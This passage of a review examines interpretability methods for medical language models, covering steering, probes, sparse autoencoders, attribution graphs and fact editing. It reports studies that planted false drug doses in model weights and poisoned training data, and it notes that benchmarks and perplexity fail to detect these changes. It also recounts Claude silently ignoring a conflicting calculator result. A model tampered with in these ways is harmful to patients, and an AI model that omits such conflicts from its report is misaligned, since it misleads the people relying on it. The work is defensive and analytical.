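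The researchers ran four controls to test other explanations. They shuffled the chapter labels and repeated the whole search, in case the procedure finds helpful directions even in meaningless groups. They also tried adding the direction of the wrong chapter and random directions of the same size. The fourth control added the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter, in case the concept center was just a direction for "answer H". It wasn't, since the two directions were almost at right angles and the letter direction didn't reproduce the effect. The paper reports figures for every model only for the random-direction control. The last column below shows the effect after subtracting that of a random direction.

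| Model | Correct letter before steering | Change (points) | 95% interval | Change minus random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.85 | 6.52 to 7.19 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 46.5% | +5.15 | 4.75 to 5.55 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.92 | 6.45 to 7.39 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.06 | 3.64 to 4.47 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.80 | 6.95 to 8.67 | +6.4 |
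| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.58 | 0.53 to 0.62 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.54 | 1.15 to 1.94 | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 32.1% | +0.15 | −0.05 to 0.36 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.14 | −0.05 to 0.36 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.93 | 1.54 to 2.31 | +2.5 |

The evidence is good for Qwen but weak for Gemma. In two of the large Gemma models, the interval includes zero, and in the small MedGemma, a random direction did slightly better than the medical one. The researchers attribute the MedGemma result to the sparse autoencoder, which they took from the model's non-medical parent. Where the last column is larger than the effect, random directions made the model worse.

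The prompt printed in the paper also contains a mistake. From the seventh option on, each chapter name is paired with the next chapter's code numbers, so "circulatory system" has the numbers for respiratory disease. A heart attack has the code 410, which the prompt lists under sense organs. If the models received the prompt in this form, the mistake may explain some of the low starting scores, and steering may have improved scores partly by compensating for it. The paper's chapter counts also add up to 9,217 notes instead of the stated 8,617.

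The chapters were about equally readable at every depth, but in the Qwen models steering worked best about 60% to 85% of the way through the layers. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention moved the answer by 0.283 at one depth and by 0.022 at another where the chapter was just as easy to read. Marinescu and colleagues recommend retraining a model at the layers where their map places the knowledge, but this result suggests those may be the wrong layers for correcting a model.

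II-Medical-8B's activations separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model in the study, but its answers were only as accurate as guessing. It gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and got 6.2% right. A tester who saw only its answers would have concluded that it couldn't distinguish one kind of disease from another.

### From a chapter to a dose

A concept center is too coarse to capture the details that can make a medical answer dangerous. Metformin patients mostly belong to the chapter for endocrine, nutritional, metabolic and immune disorders, which also contains gout. The UK rule for metformin is different for a patient with an eGFR of 29 than for one with an eGFR of 31, but both fall in the same chapter. A model could therefore strongly activate the right concept center while recommending 2000 mg of metformin to someone who should take none. The researchers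 chose chapters partly because they doubted that the activations would distinguish thousands of individual codes. Contraindications are even harder to capture, because each is a relation between a drug and a condition, which diagnosis codes don't record.

The practical gains were small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had three models write a diagnosis for 1,624 notes while steering them towards the correct chapter throughout. Steering produced 1.1, 1.2 and 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, and two of the three gains were statistically significant on their own. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was 18 notes. Steering in random directions didn't help, and steering towards the wrong chapter made the results worse. The researchers argue that a hospital system would know which department it serves and could steer accordingly. But in the experiment the direction always matched the patient's actual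 diagnosis, and in a hospital patients sometimes turn up in the wrong department.

A hospital could also name the model's department in the prompt, which requires no access to the activations. In the multiple-choice task, a prompt that assigned the model the matching specialty raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The same paper reports that concept centers predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles with no assigned role, as a matching specialist, and as a specialist from another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which was which. Before the comparisons began, the researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer that had activated the musculoskeletal direction more strongly.

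Excluding ties, the prediction was right for 55.7% of 194 judgments, which is consistent with chance. This rose to 66% in the half with the larger differences in activation and to 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter. The paper's introduction gives only the 76%. In the other three quarters, the prediction was right for 70 of 144 judgments, slightly fewer than the 72 expected by chance. The analysis plan described in the paper calls for a breakdown by type of comparison, not by the size of the difference. The judgments also weren't independent, because they came from 38 cases, with up to six per case.

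The musculoskeletal direction may have been measuring whether an answer stayed on topic, which would be a simpler explanation for what agreement there was. The prediction worked best when one of the two answers came from the wrong kind of specialist, and the raters complained that such answers discussed irrelevant blood diseases. Measuring relevance would be useful for a monitor, but it wouldn't catch a wrong dose in an answer about the right disease. The researchers also excluded three cases about specific literature, which were perhaps the most interesting ones for verification. Raters had complained of fabricated references in these cases, but the researchers left them out, reasoning that a model without web access can't look references up.

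### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Two papers from 2025 made many researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders are worth the effort. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did worse than ordinary probes. Wu and colleagues found that simpler methods, including prompting, outperformed the autoencoders at both steering models and detecting concepts.

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found similar problems elsewhere. In one benchmark for controlling the language of a model's output, a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the sparse-autoencoder version scored 42.3, although the two used different layers. In several tests, sparse autoencoders trained on networks with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those trained on real models, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature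 reflects something the model learned. The reviewers also warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is missing, because a more specialised feature may be active instead. For example, if a safety monitor relies on a feature for "unsafe in kidney failure", that feature could stay at zero for metformin because a separate metformin feature represents the danger.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared directions from a sparse autoencoder with raw differences between average activations in the same models, at the same layers and strengths. In Qwen3-8B, the raw direction raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.3 points at best, and the sparse-autoencoder direction by 3.8. In II-Medical-8B, the figures were 4.9 and 7.3. To test the common complaint that retraining a sparse autoencoder produces different features, they trained a new one. Its 17 chapter directions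 closely matched the old ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean identical directions). This addresses the complaint for broad chapters, but they expect the problem to be worst for finer concepts.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for questions a researcher can state in advance, such as whether the patient has kidney failure. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

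In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) studied small models that read intensive-care patients' discharge notes and predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such models can learn to rely on templates, separators and other formatting quirks, which may no longer help predict death when another hospital formats its notes differently. A language model labelled each sparse-autoencoder feature as clinical or as an artifact, and Mu and Chen subtracted the artifacts while training the predictor. The resulting models predicted deaths better than the same models with ordinary training.

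Their system also lists the features behind each prediction. It multiplies how active a feature is by how strongly the risk score responds to it, which estimates how the score would change if the feature were absent. Mu and Chen tested these estimates on 30 notes by removing the features one by one, and the estimated and measured effects ranked the features in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.976. A doctor could use the list to check whether an alert came from signs of organ failure or from a line of dashes. The feature names still depend on a language model's labels.

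### An unstated diagnosis

Attribution graphs are meant to recover the intermediate steps that lead to an answer, which a list of contributing features doesn't show. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, with 30 million features that people can often name. For a given prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added terms to correct the substitute's errors. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, discarded the minor contributions, and grouped related features by hand.

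The main medical example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt asks which one other symptom to ask about, and Claude answers "visual disturbances". This is a sensible choice because the case suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by features for blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

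The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers had to check it in the real model. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for other pre-eclampsia symptoms weakened, and Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis in the graph. This is good evidence that Claude used an unstated diagnosis to choose its question. For the metformin question, the same approach might show whether an answer of 1000 mg depended on the eGFR band or on a crude habit of halving the dose. The answer can also depend on both. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a route through "Texas" as well as a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

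Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Other medical examples were less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to tell heart failure from a blocked artery. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses. They warn against taking their case study as a reason to trust medical answers without an expert.

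The researchers also found a mechanism that might explain some confident medical errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. His familiar name apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features, Claude declined to answer. A question about an obscure dosing rule for a well-known drug could plausibly cause the same failure, though they didn't test one.

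### Activations translated into English

Attribution graphs take a lot of expert work. A newer method, the natural-language autoencoder, produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in English, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

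quality = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* tests a description of an activation by trying to reconstruct the activation from it, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can grade the description directly. A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

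The test doesn't require every sentence in a description to be true, and many aren't. For a text about Korean historical records, the descriptions correctly identified the subject but also named a source that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other specifics, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers ran no medical tests, but the difference in reliability would be awkward for medicine, because a theme such as "a question about drug doses in kidney disease" would probably be correct while a specific such as "1000 mg" would need checking.

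The descriptions are more useful as leads. In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own figure. An attribution graph supported this. A hospital with access to a model's activations could use the same approach to investigate whether a dose came from the handbook page in the prompt or from the model's weights.

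Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to use several layers and positions at once and to produce fewer false claims. They also built tests of whether it can expose hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, and catch a fabrication that the model doesn't admit to. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but long training made some of them worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a better reconstruction score means the method is better for auditing a model.

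### A model built around named concepts

All these methods try to explain a model after training. The company Guide Labs instead built a model whose final step runs through named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. To get a list of concepts for training, the researchers extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

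Just before the output, Steerling-8B expresses its activations as a sum of these concepts plus a remainder without names. The score for each possible next token is then also a sum:

score = (strength of concept 1 × its push towards the token) + (strength of concept 2 × its push) + … + remainder

This breakdown is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations. If the model answered "1000" to the metformin question, a pharmacist could see how much a concept such as "kidney disease" had contributed, and a developer could strengthen or weaken that concept. The model can also retrieve similar training text.

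Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the larger ones predicted which concepts a text contains more accurately, relied more on named concepts and less on the remainder, and represented the concepts in ways that matched their labels more closely. They present these results as evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. If the trend continues, bigger models of this kind will be easier to interpret, contrary to what many people expect. The loss in performance was modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

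However, the exact sum covers only the last step. The concept layer has about 4% of the weights, and an ordinary network with the other 96% determines how active each concept is. If that network processed the eGFR incorrectly and "kidney disease" therefore contributed too little to an answer, the sum would show the small contribution but not the error that caused it. A dosing rule also isn't a concept in this sense. "Metformin", "kidney disease" and "maximum dose" could all be active whether the answer is 1000 mg or 2000 mg.

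## Experiments that change a model from the inside

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, so changing the model is a stricter test. Researchers who know where a model stores the metformin rule should be able to correct a wrong dose without disturbing other answers, and to notice when someone else has altered the rule.

### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

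Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran the most direct medical version of this test. They gave two small open-weight models 400 patient cases, of which physicians had labelled 144 as hazards and 256 as harmless. Each model had to classify each case as a hazard or harmless and recommend an action, such as calling 911 or contacting a doctor.

Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. Yet a probe trained on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output, and they tried four ways to close it.

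For concept steering, the researchers used Steerling-8B, the model built around named concepts, and overwrote the strengths of the 20 concepts most closely linked to each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they set 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder to their average level in hazards that Qwen had flagged. The other two methods are nearly the same. Both subtract the average activations for missed hazards from the average for flagged ones, then add the resulting direction while Qwen writes its answer. The paper calls this activation patching at layer 22 and a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23.

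| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, best setting (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, standard strength (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, 5 times the strength (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
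| Truthfulness vector, standard strength (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, standard strength (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, 10 times the strength (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. Its best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model miss more hazards. But Steerling-8B was a poor subject for this test because it barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so many of its correct detections were probably luck.

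Basu and colleagues report that intervening through a sparse autoencoder changed no outputs, whether they set the hazard features to their usual level, doubled them, or changed random features instead. They suggest that later layers compensated. However, their method also replaces the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few answers, so I suspect that the intervention never reached the model. The autoencoder was also weak. The researchers trained it on about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, and a typical token activated 1,455 of its features, compared with 100 in the Qwen3-8B autoencoder that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

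Strong steering with the truthfulness vector worked best, gaining 15 more detections than it lost. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could try a random direction at that strength. At half the strength, the truthfulness vector gained ten more detections than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it gained, so the choice of direction probably did matter. But they calculated the vector from the same hazards they tested it on. They also don't report how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms. Without that number, we can't rule out that the vector simply makes Qwen recommend a doctor more often, which would correct many missed hazards but be of little use to a clinic.

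### How big the gap is

The 53-point gap compares two different scales. Sensitivity depends on one threshold, while AUROC covers all of them. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, the two are easy to connect:

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

where specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Qwen's specificity was 84%, so its answers have an AUROC of about 0.65, and the gap to the probe is 0.33. In terms of accuracy, the probe got 96% of the cases right and Qwen's answers got 70%.

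Part of the remaining gap comes from the researchers scoring answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor". They had told Qwen in the prompt that it was helping a care coordinator, so it often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead, which the search missed. A refined search in the appendix raises Qwen's sensitivity to 73%, or 105 of the 144 hazards.

That correction also affects the steering results. At least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards weren't missed, so the direction from missed to flagged hazards partly reflected differences in how the advice was phrased. Some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording. Basu and colleagues used the faulty labels to build the direction, which they overlook when they argue that the scoring problem doesn't bias the comparison because it applies equally with and without steering.

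Of the 132 hazards that a physician wrote for the study, 37 concern privacy or patients not taking their prescriptions. The list of phrases covers only emergencies and prompt contact with a doctor, so a sensible warning about privacy would count as a miss. The probe's task was also easier because it was trained on the physicians' labels of what counts as a hazard, whereas Qwen got only a five-sentence instruction.

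The source of the cases is a more serious concern. One of the researchers wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Suppose a classifier has no medical knowledge but can distinguish the physician's prose from real messages, and it labels everything the physician wrote as a hazard. Its sensitivity would be 92% (132/144) and its specificity 73% (188/256). Its AUROC would be 0.83 and its accuracy 80%, well above the accuracy of Qwen's answers under the original scoring.

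The paper breaks down the models' answers by source but not the probe's results, so it doesn't show how much the probe relied on the source of each case. The published numbers do set some limits. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 1.8% of hazard-harmless pairs the wrong way round. Even if all those mistakes were between two physician-written cases, the AUROC among the physician-written cases would be about 0.92, so the probe must have picked up more than the source. By the same arithmetic, its AUROC could be as low as 0.70 among the real messages, which are the cases that resemble what a clinic would receive.

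The probe also scored 0.96 at the first layer tested, before the model had processed the text much. Judging that a patient is in danger should take more processing than that. Words common in descriptions of emergencies may be enough for the probe to reach this score, and a simple classifier that only counted words would have been a useful comparison.

### The same case with and without answer options

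*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of mixed sources by keeping the case text fixed. The study gave three open-weight models 60 symptom descriptions, once with four lettered options, ranging from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department, and once with a request for a free-text answer.

The free-text format helped the smallest model and hurt the two larger ones, though the difference for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a case needed emergency care from the model's activations, either on the case text or at the decision point, just before the model starts its answer.

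| Model | Free text minus multiple choice (points) | Probe on case text | Probe at decision, multiple choice | Probe at decision, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.7 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.0 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The probes did equally well on the case text in both formats. This had to happen, because a language model processes text from left to right and the lettered options came after the case. As the researchers acknowledge, the options couldn't change the activations on the case text.

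The evidence from the decision point, just before the model gives a multiple-choice answer, is more informative. There, the three medical features the researchers had identified in each model were inactive. In the two Gemma models, features that respond most strongly to the answer instructions made up more than 91% of the total direct effect on the four answer letters. Natural-language autoencoder descriptions were available only for the 12B model, and in all 60 cases the description at the decision point was mainly about the multiple-choice format and mentioned medicine second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the strongest correlates of the format effect appear where the model selects its answer, not where it reads the case.

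The probe scores don't explain the effect, however, because the urgency signal weakens about as much before a free-text answer as before a multiple-choice letter. In Qwen3-8B the probe's score falls to chance, but the model still got three quarters of the multiple-choice cases right. Information about urgency must have reached its answers in a form the probe couldn't detect. The probe used sparse-autoencoder features, and the autoencoder for Qwen3-8B fails to reconstruct about a third of the activations.

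An ordinary test of the answers explained more about the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 14 cases correctly in free text but not in multiple choice. Each time, its multiple-choice answer was to see a doctor in a few weeks when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers tried every possible matching of options to letters, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to an average of almost 70%, about the same as with free text. The original arrangement of the options had apparently caused most of the problem, and testing this required no access to the activations.

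In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the activations at the end of the multiple-choice prompt predicted moderately well which cases would change between right and wrong when the format changed to free text, with an AUROC of about 0.77. A hospital might use a signal like this to decide which answers need a second look. But removing or steering the features linked to the format changed at most two of the 60 answers, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't claim to have found why answers change with the format. They plan to patch activations between matching decision points next.

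Together, the two triage papers support the claim that a model's activations on a case contain information about urgency, that the final answer often doesn't reflect this information, and that changing one layer rarely fixes the answer. Neither paper shows that a model reached the correct triage decision internally and then gave a different answer.

### Whether interpretability has to fix anything

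In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge work on model internals by the decisions it improves, and compare it with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. By that standard, a good probe score is not enough, and the triage experiments on Qwen lack an important comparison. Basu and colleagues tried a prompt about urgent symptoms on Steerling-8B but don't report trying it on Qwen.

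Orgad and colleagues also have uses in mind besides correcting the model. Activation patching may show that a clinical prediction depends too much on a patient's demographic group, which could persuade a hospital not to use the model. Tracing a model's errors to particular training examples has helped researchers find mislabelled data. Signals of uncertainty inside a model can help decide whether to return its answer or pass the question to something better. Basu and colleagues propose a similar use, in which the probe would run alongside the model and send suspicious cases to a human. That could work even if steering never does, as long as the probe performs well on real messages.

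Orgad and colleagues admit that successes like these are a small fraction of the literature, and that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that studying internals works better than simpler methods. They also discuss David Bau's objection that nobody can predict which findings will turn out to be useful. They reply that exploratory work should continue, but that researchers should keep track of what it makes possible. This seems reasonable for medicine. A hospital needs to know whether a tool catches errors that simpler checks miss, but it doesn't need a complete theory of the model.

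### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Steering changes the activations and has to be repeated for every answer. Model editing changes the weights, so a correction would be permanent. The best-known method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They started by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times:

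1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one of the saved activations.

The score is the probability that the restored activation brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, noise with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

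Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers seemed to produce most of this effect, which fits the idea that those parts work like a lookup table.

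To test that idea, they wrote new facts into one of those layers. They treated its weights as a linear associative memory W, found the key k that the model computes for the subject, and searched for a value v that would make the model give the new answer. They then changed the weights as little as possible while making sure that the key returned exactly that value:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

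C summarises the keys that the layer computes for a large sample of ordinary text, so the formula can avoid disturbing directions that are heavily used for other facts. The method is called rank-one model editing (ROME) because the change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

In the three-drug network from earlier, the keys are evenly spread, so C drops out and the change is just (v − Wk)kᵀ. An edit that makes the network call metformin an antibiotic changes metformin's output from (1.5, 1.5, −3) to the antibiotic value, (−1, 2, 2). The other drugs' keys overlap with metformin's, so their outputs change too. The score for the correct class falls from 9 to 6.75 for aciclovir and from 9 to 2.25 for cefepime. The correct class still ranks first for both drugs, so a test of only the top answer would not detect the damage, but another edit could now change cefepime's top answer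 much more easily.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the desired answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so for 99.6%. It is harder to make an edit that also works when the question is reworded and that leaves other facts alone. Meng and colleagues report that, on a more difficult set of invented facts, ROME was the only method they tried that did well on both.

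*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the edits worked because tracing had found where the facts were, checking fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If so, an edit should work best in the layers where restoring activations recovered the most information about that fact.

Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the tracing effect at a layer did not reliably predict whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change, but edits to the usual layers still worked.

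One reason for caution is that nearly all the edits succeeded. Average scores were above 96% in every layer except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed a version of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped predict success on that version, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

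A developer can change a model's answer about metformin by editing a layer where tracing finds little about metformin. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the developer has found the original rule, which may still be in the weights. If it is, it could reappear when a doctor phrases the question in a way the edit doesn't cover.

### Correcting medical facts

Medical corrections are rarely as simple as editing a model to place the Space Needle in another city. For example, the FDA's 2016 revision of the metformin rule changed several things at once, and a model has to apply all of them to patients whose case notes may not mention the rule.

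Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, built a test called MedEditBench to check whether edited models can use a new medical fact, not just repeat it. They also had the model write an explanation of the new fact, then edited the weights towards that explanation instead of the bare answer. This consistently improved both the edits and their generalisation across several models and editing methods. The improvement fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about varied wording.

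Updating a whole guideline also requires many edits at once. *MedMKEB* (2025), a benchmark for editing medical models that handle images and text, describes a general method called MEMIT that can insert large numbers of facts together. But *MedREK* (2025) notes that methods for medicine mostly handle one edit at a time, even though a revised guideline or a retracted study often affects several related facts. In the three-drug network, each edit reduced the margin for other answers, so a few hundred dose changes could disrupt those answers more than a single change would.

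MedREK's own approach is retrieval-based editing, which generally means keeping corrections in a separate store and fetching the relevant one when a question comes in. Beyond accuracy, the advantage for a hospital is that the store can include dates and authors, much like the list of changes to the BNF, and a pharmacist can read it. An edit to the weights leaves no such record unless the developer keeps one.

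### False facts in the weights

Someone could quietly insert a wrong dose into a model in the same way that a developer could correct one. Han, Nebelung and colleagues altered about 1.1% of the weights of several open-weight models to insert false medical claims (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024). One altered model gave the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) as 8,000 mg instead of 4,000 mg, an error that could destroy a patient's liver. Another described aspirin as safe for all children, although it can cause a life-threatening condition in children recovering from flu or chickenpox.

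The researchers tested 1,025 biomedical facts. After the changes, the models assigned a much higher probability to the false claim and a lower one to the truth, even when the question was reworded. The false claims also affected related text. A model that had learned that nitroprusside, a blood pressure drug, treats high blood sugar repeated the mistake in other contexts. This makes the falsehood more convincing to a user, because a follow-up question may produce a consistent answer.

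Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, stayed the same despite these changes. It averages over an enormous range of words, so one false dose hardly affects it. An exam can detect an altered fact, but only if it includes a question about that fact. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues inserted false statements chosen to match questions from the US medical licensing exam, and 36% of the answers from Llama 3 8B changed. But a hospital doesn't know in advance which questions to ask. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and the researchers warn that larger ones may behave differently.

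Han and colleagues suggest a check that requires no understanding of the model. The official publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file containing the weights, and a hospital computes the hash of its own copy to compare. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check is a good defence against tampering after release, and it takes little computation. However, it can't show that the original was correct, and the hashes stop matching as soon as someone fine-tunes the model for a legitimate reason. Users of a closed model can't run the check.

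Some alterations may be visible in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studies the traces that ROME leaves. A ROME edit adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to every row of a weight matrix. In the three-drug network, the edit to metformin changes the rows from (1.5, 2.6), (1.5, −2.6) and (−3, 0) to (−1, 2.6), (2, −2.6) and (2, 0). Only the first column changes, because metformin's key is (1, 0). An investigator with the original weights and the list of keys could identify the edited drug.

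In real models, the same regularity can help identify the edited layer, and the altered weights contain clues about the kind of fact that changed. This is one of the few cases where researchers can answer a practical safety question by inspecting weights. But the method relies on the simple structure of a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights less regularly, and false text in the original training data leaves no clean version of the model to compare against.

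### False text in the training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their own language models on The Pile, a popular public collection of text, after replacing a small part of it with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, about one million out of 105 billion, was enough to make a model with 4 billion weights produce significantly more harmful medical text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful completions as 4.8%. The researchers altered only their own models, although a summary by NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of them work, could give the impression that they had corrupted GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

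The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks, which included questions from medical licensing exams and questions about research abstracts. Models this small probably get many of those questions wrong anyway, which limits how much damage the benchmarks could reveal. But the problem doesn't seem confined to small models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on corrupted medical data also scored close to clean versions on three standard medical tests. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating benchmark scores as a coarse first screen at most.

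Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies on their corrupted models. They prompted a model to follow the best evidence and avoid harm, gave it a relevant research abstract, and fine-tuned a model on more than 16,000 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. These results are weak evidence about current products, because the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved documents, and the tests of the first two remedies used few prompts.

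### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

A different defence worked better in the same study. It checks the answer, without examining the weights, against a knowledge graph, which is a database of medical relations such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". GPT-4 first breaks the answer into statements of this form. The software then looks for the closest concepts and relation in the graph, and flags the answer if the graph doesn't contain the statement. For negative statements the rule has to be reversed, so that the software accepts "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" because the graph has no entry for aspirin treating it.

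The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, and it classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These three numbers are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 passages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 656 | 58 |
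| Harmless | 161 | 125 |

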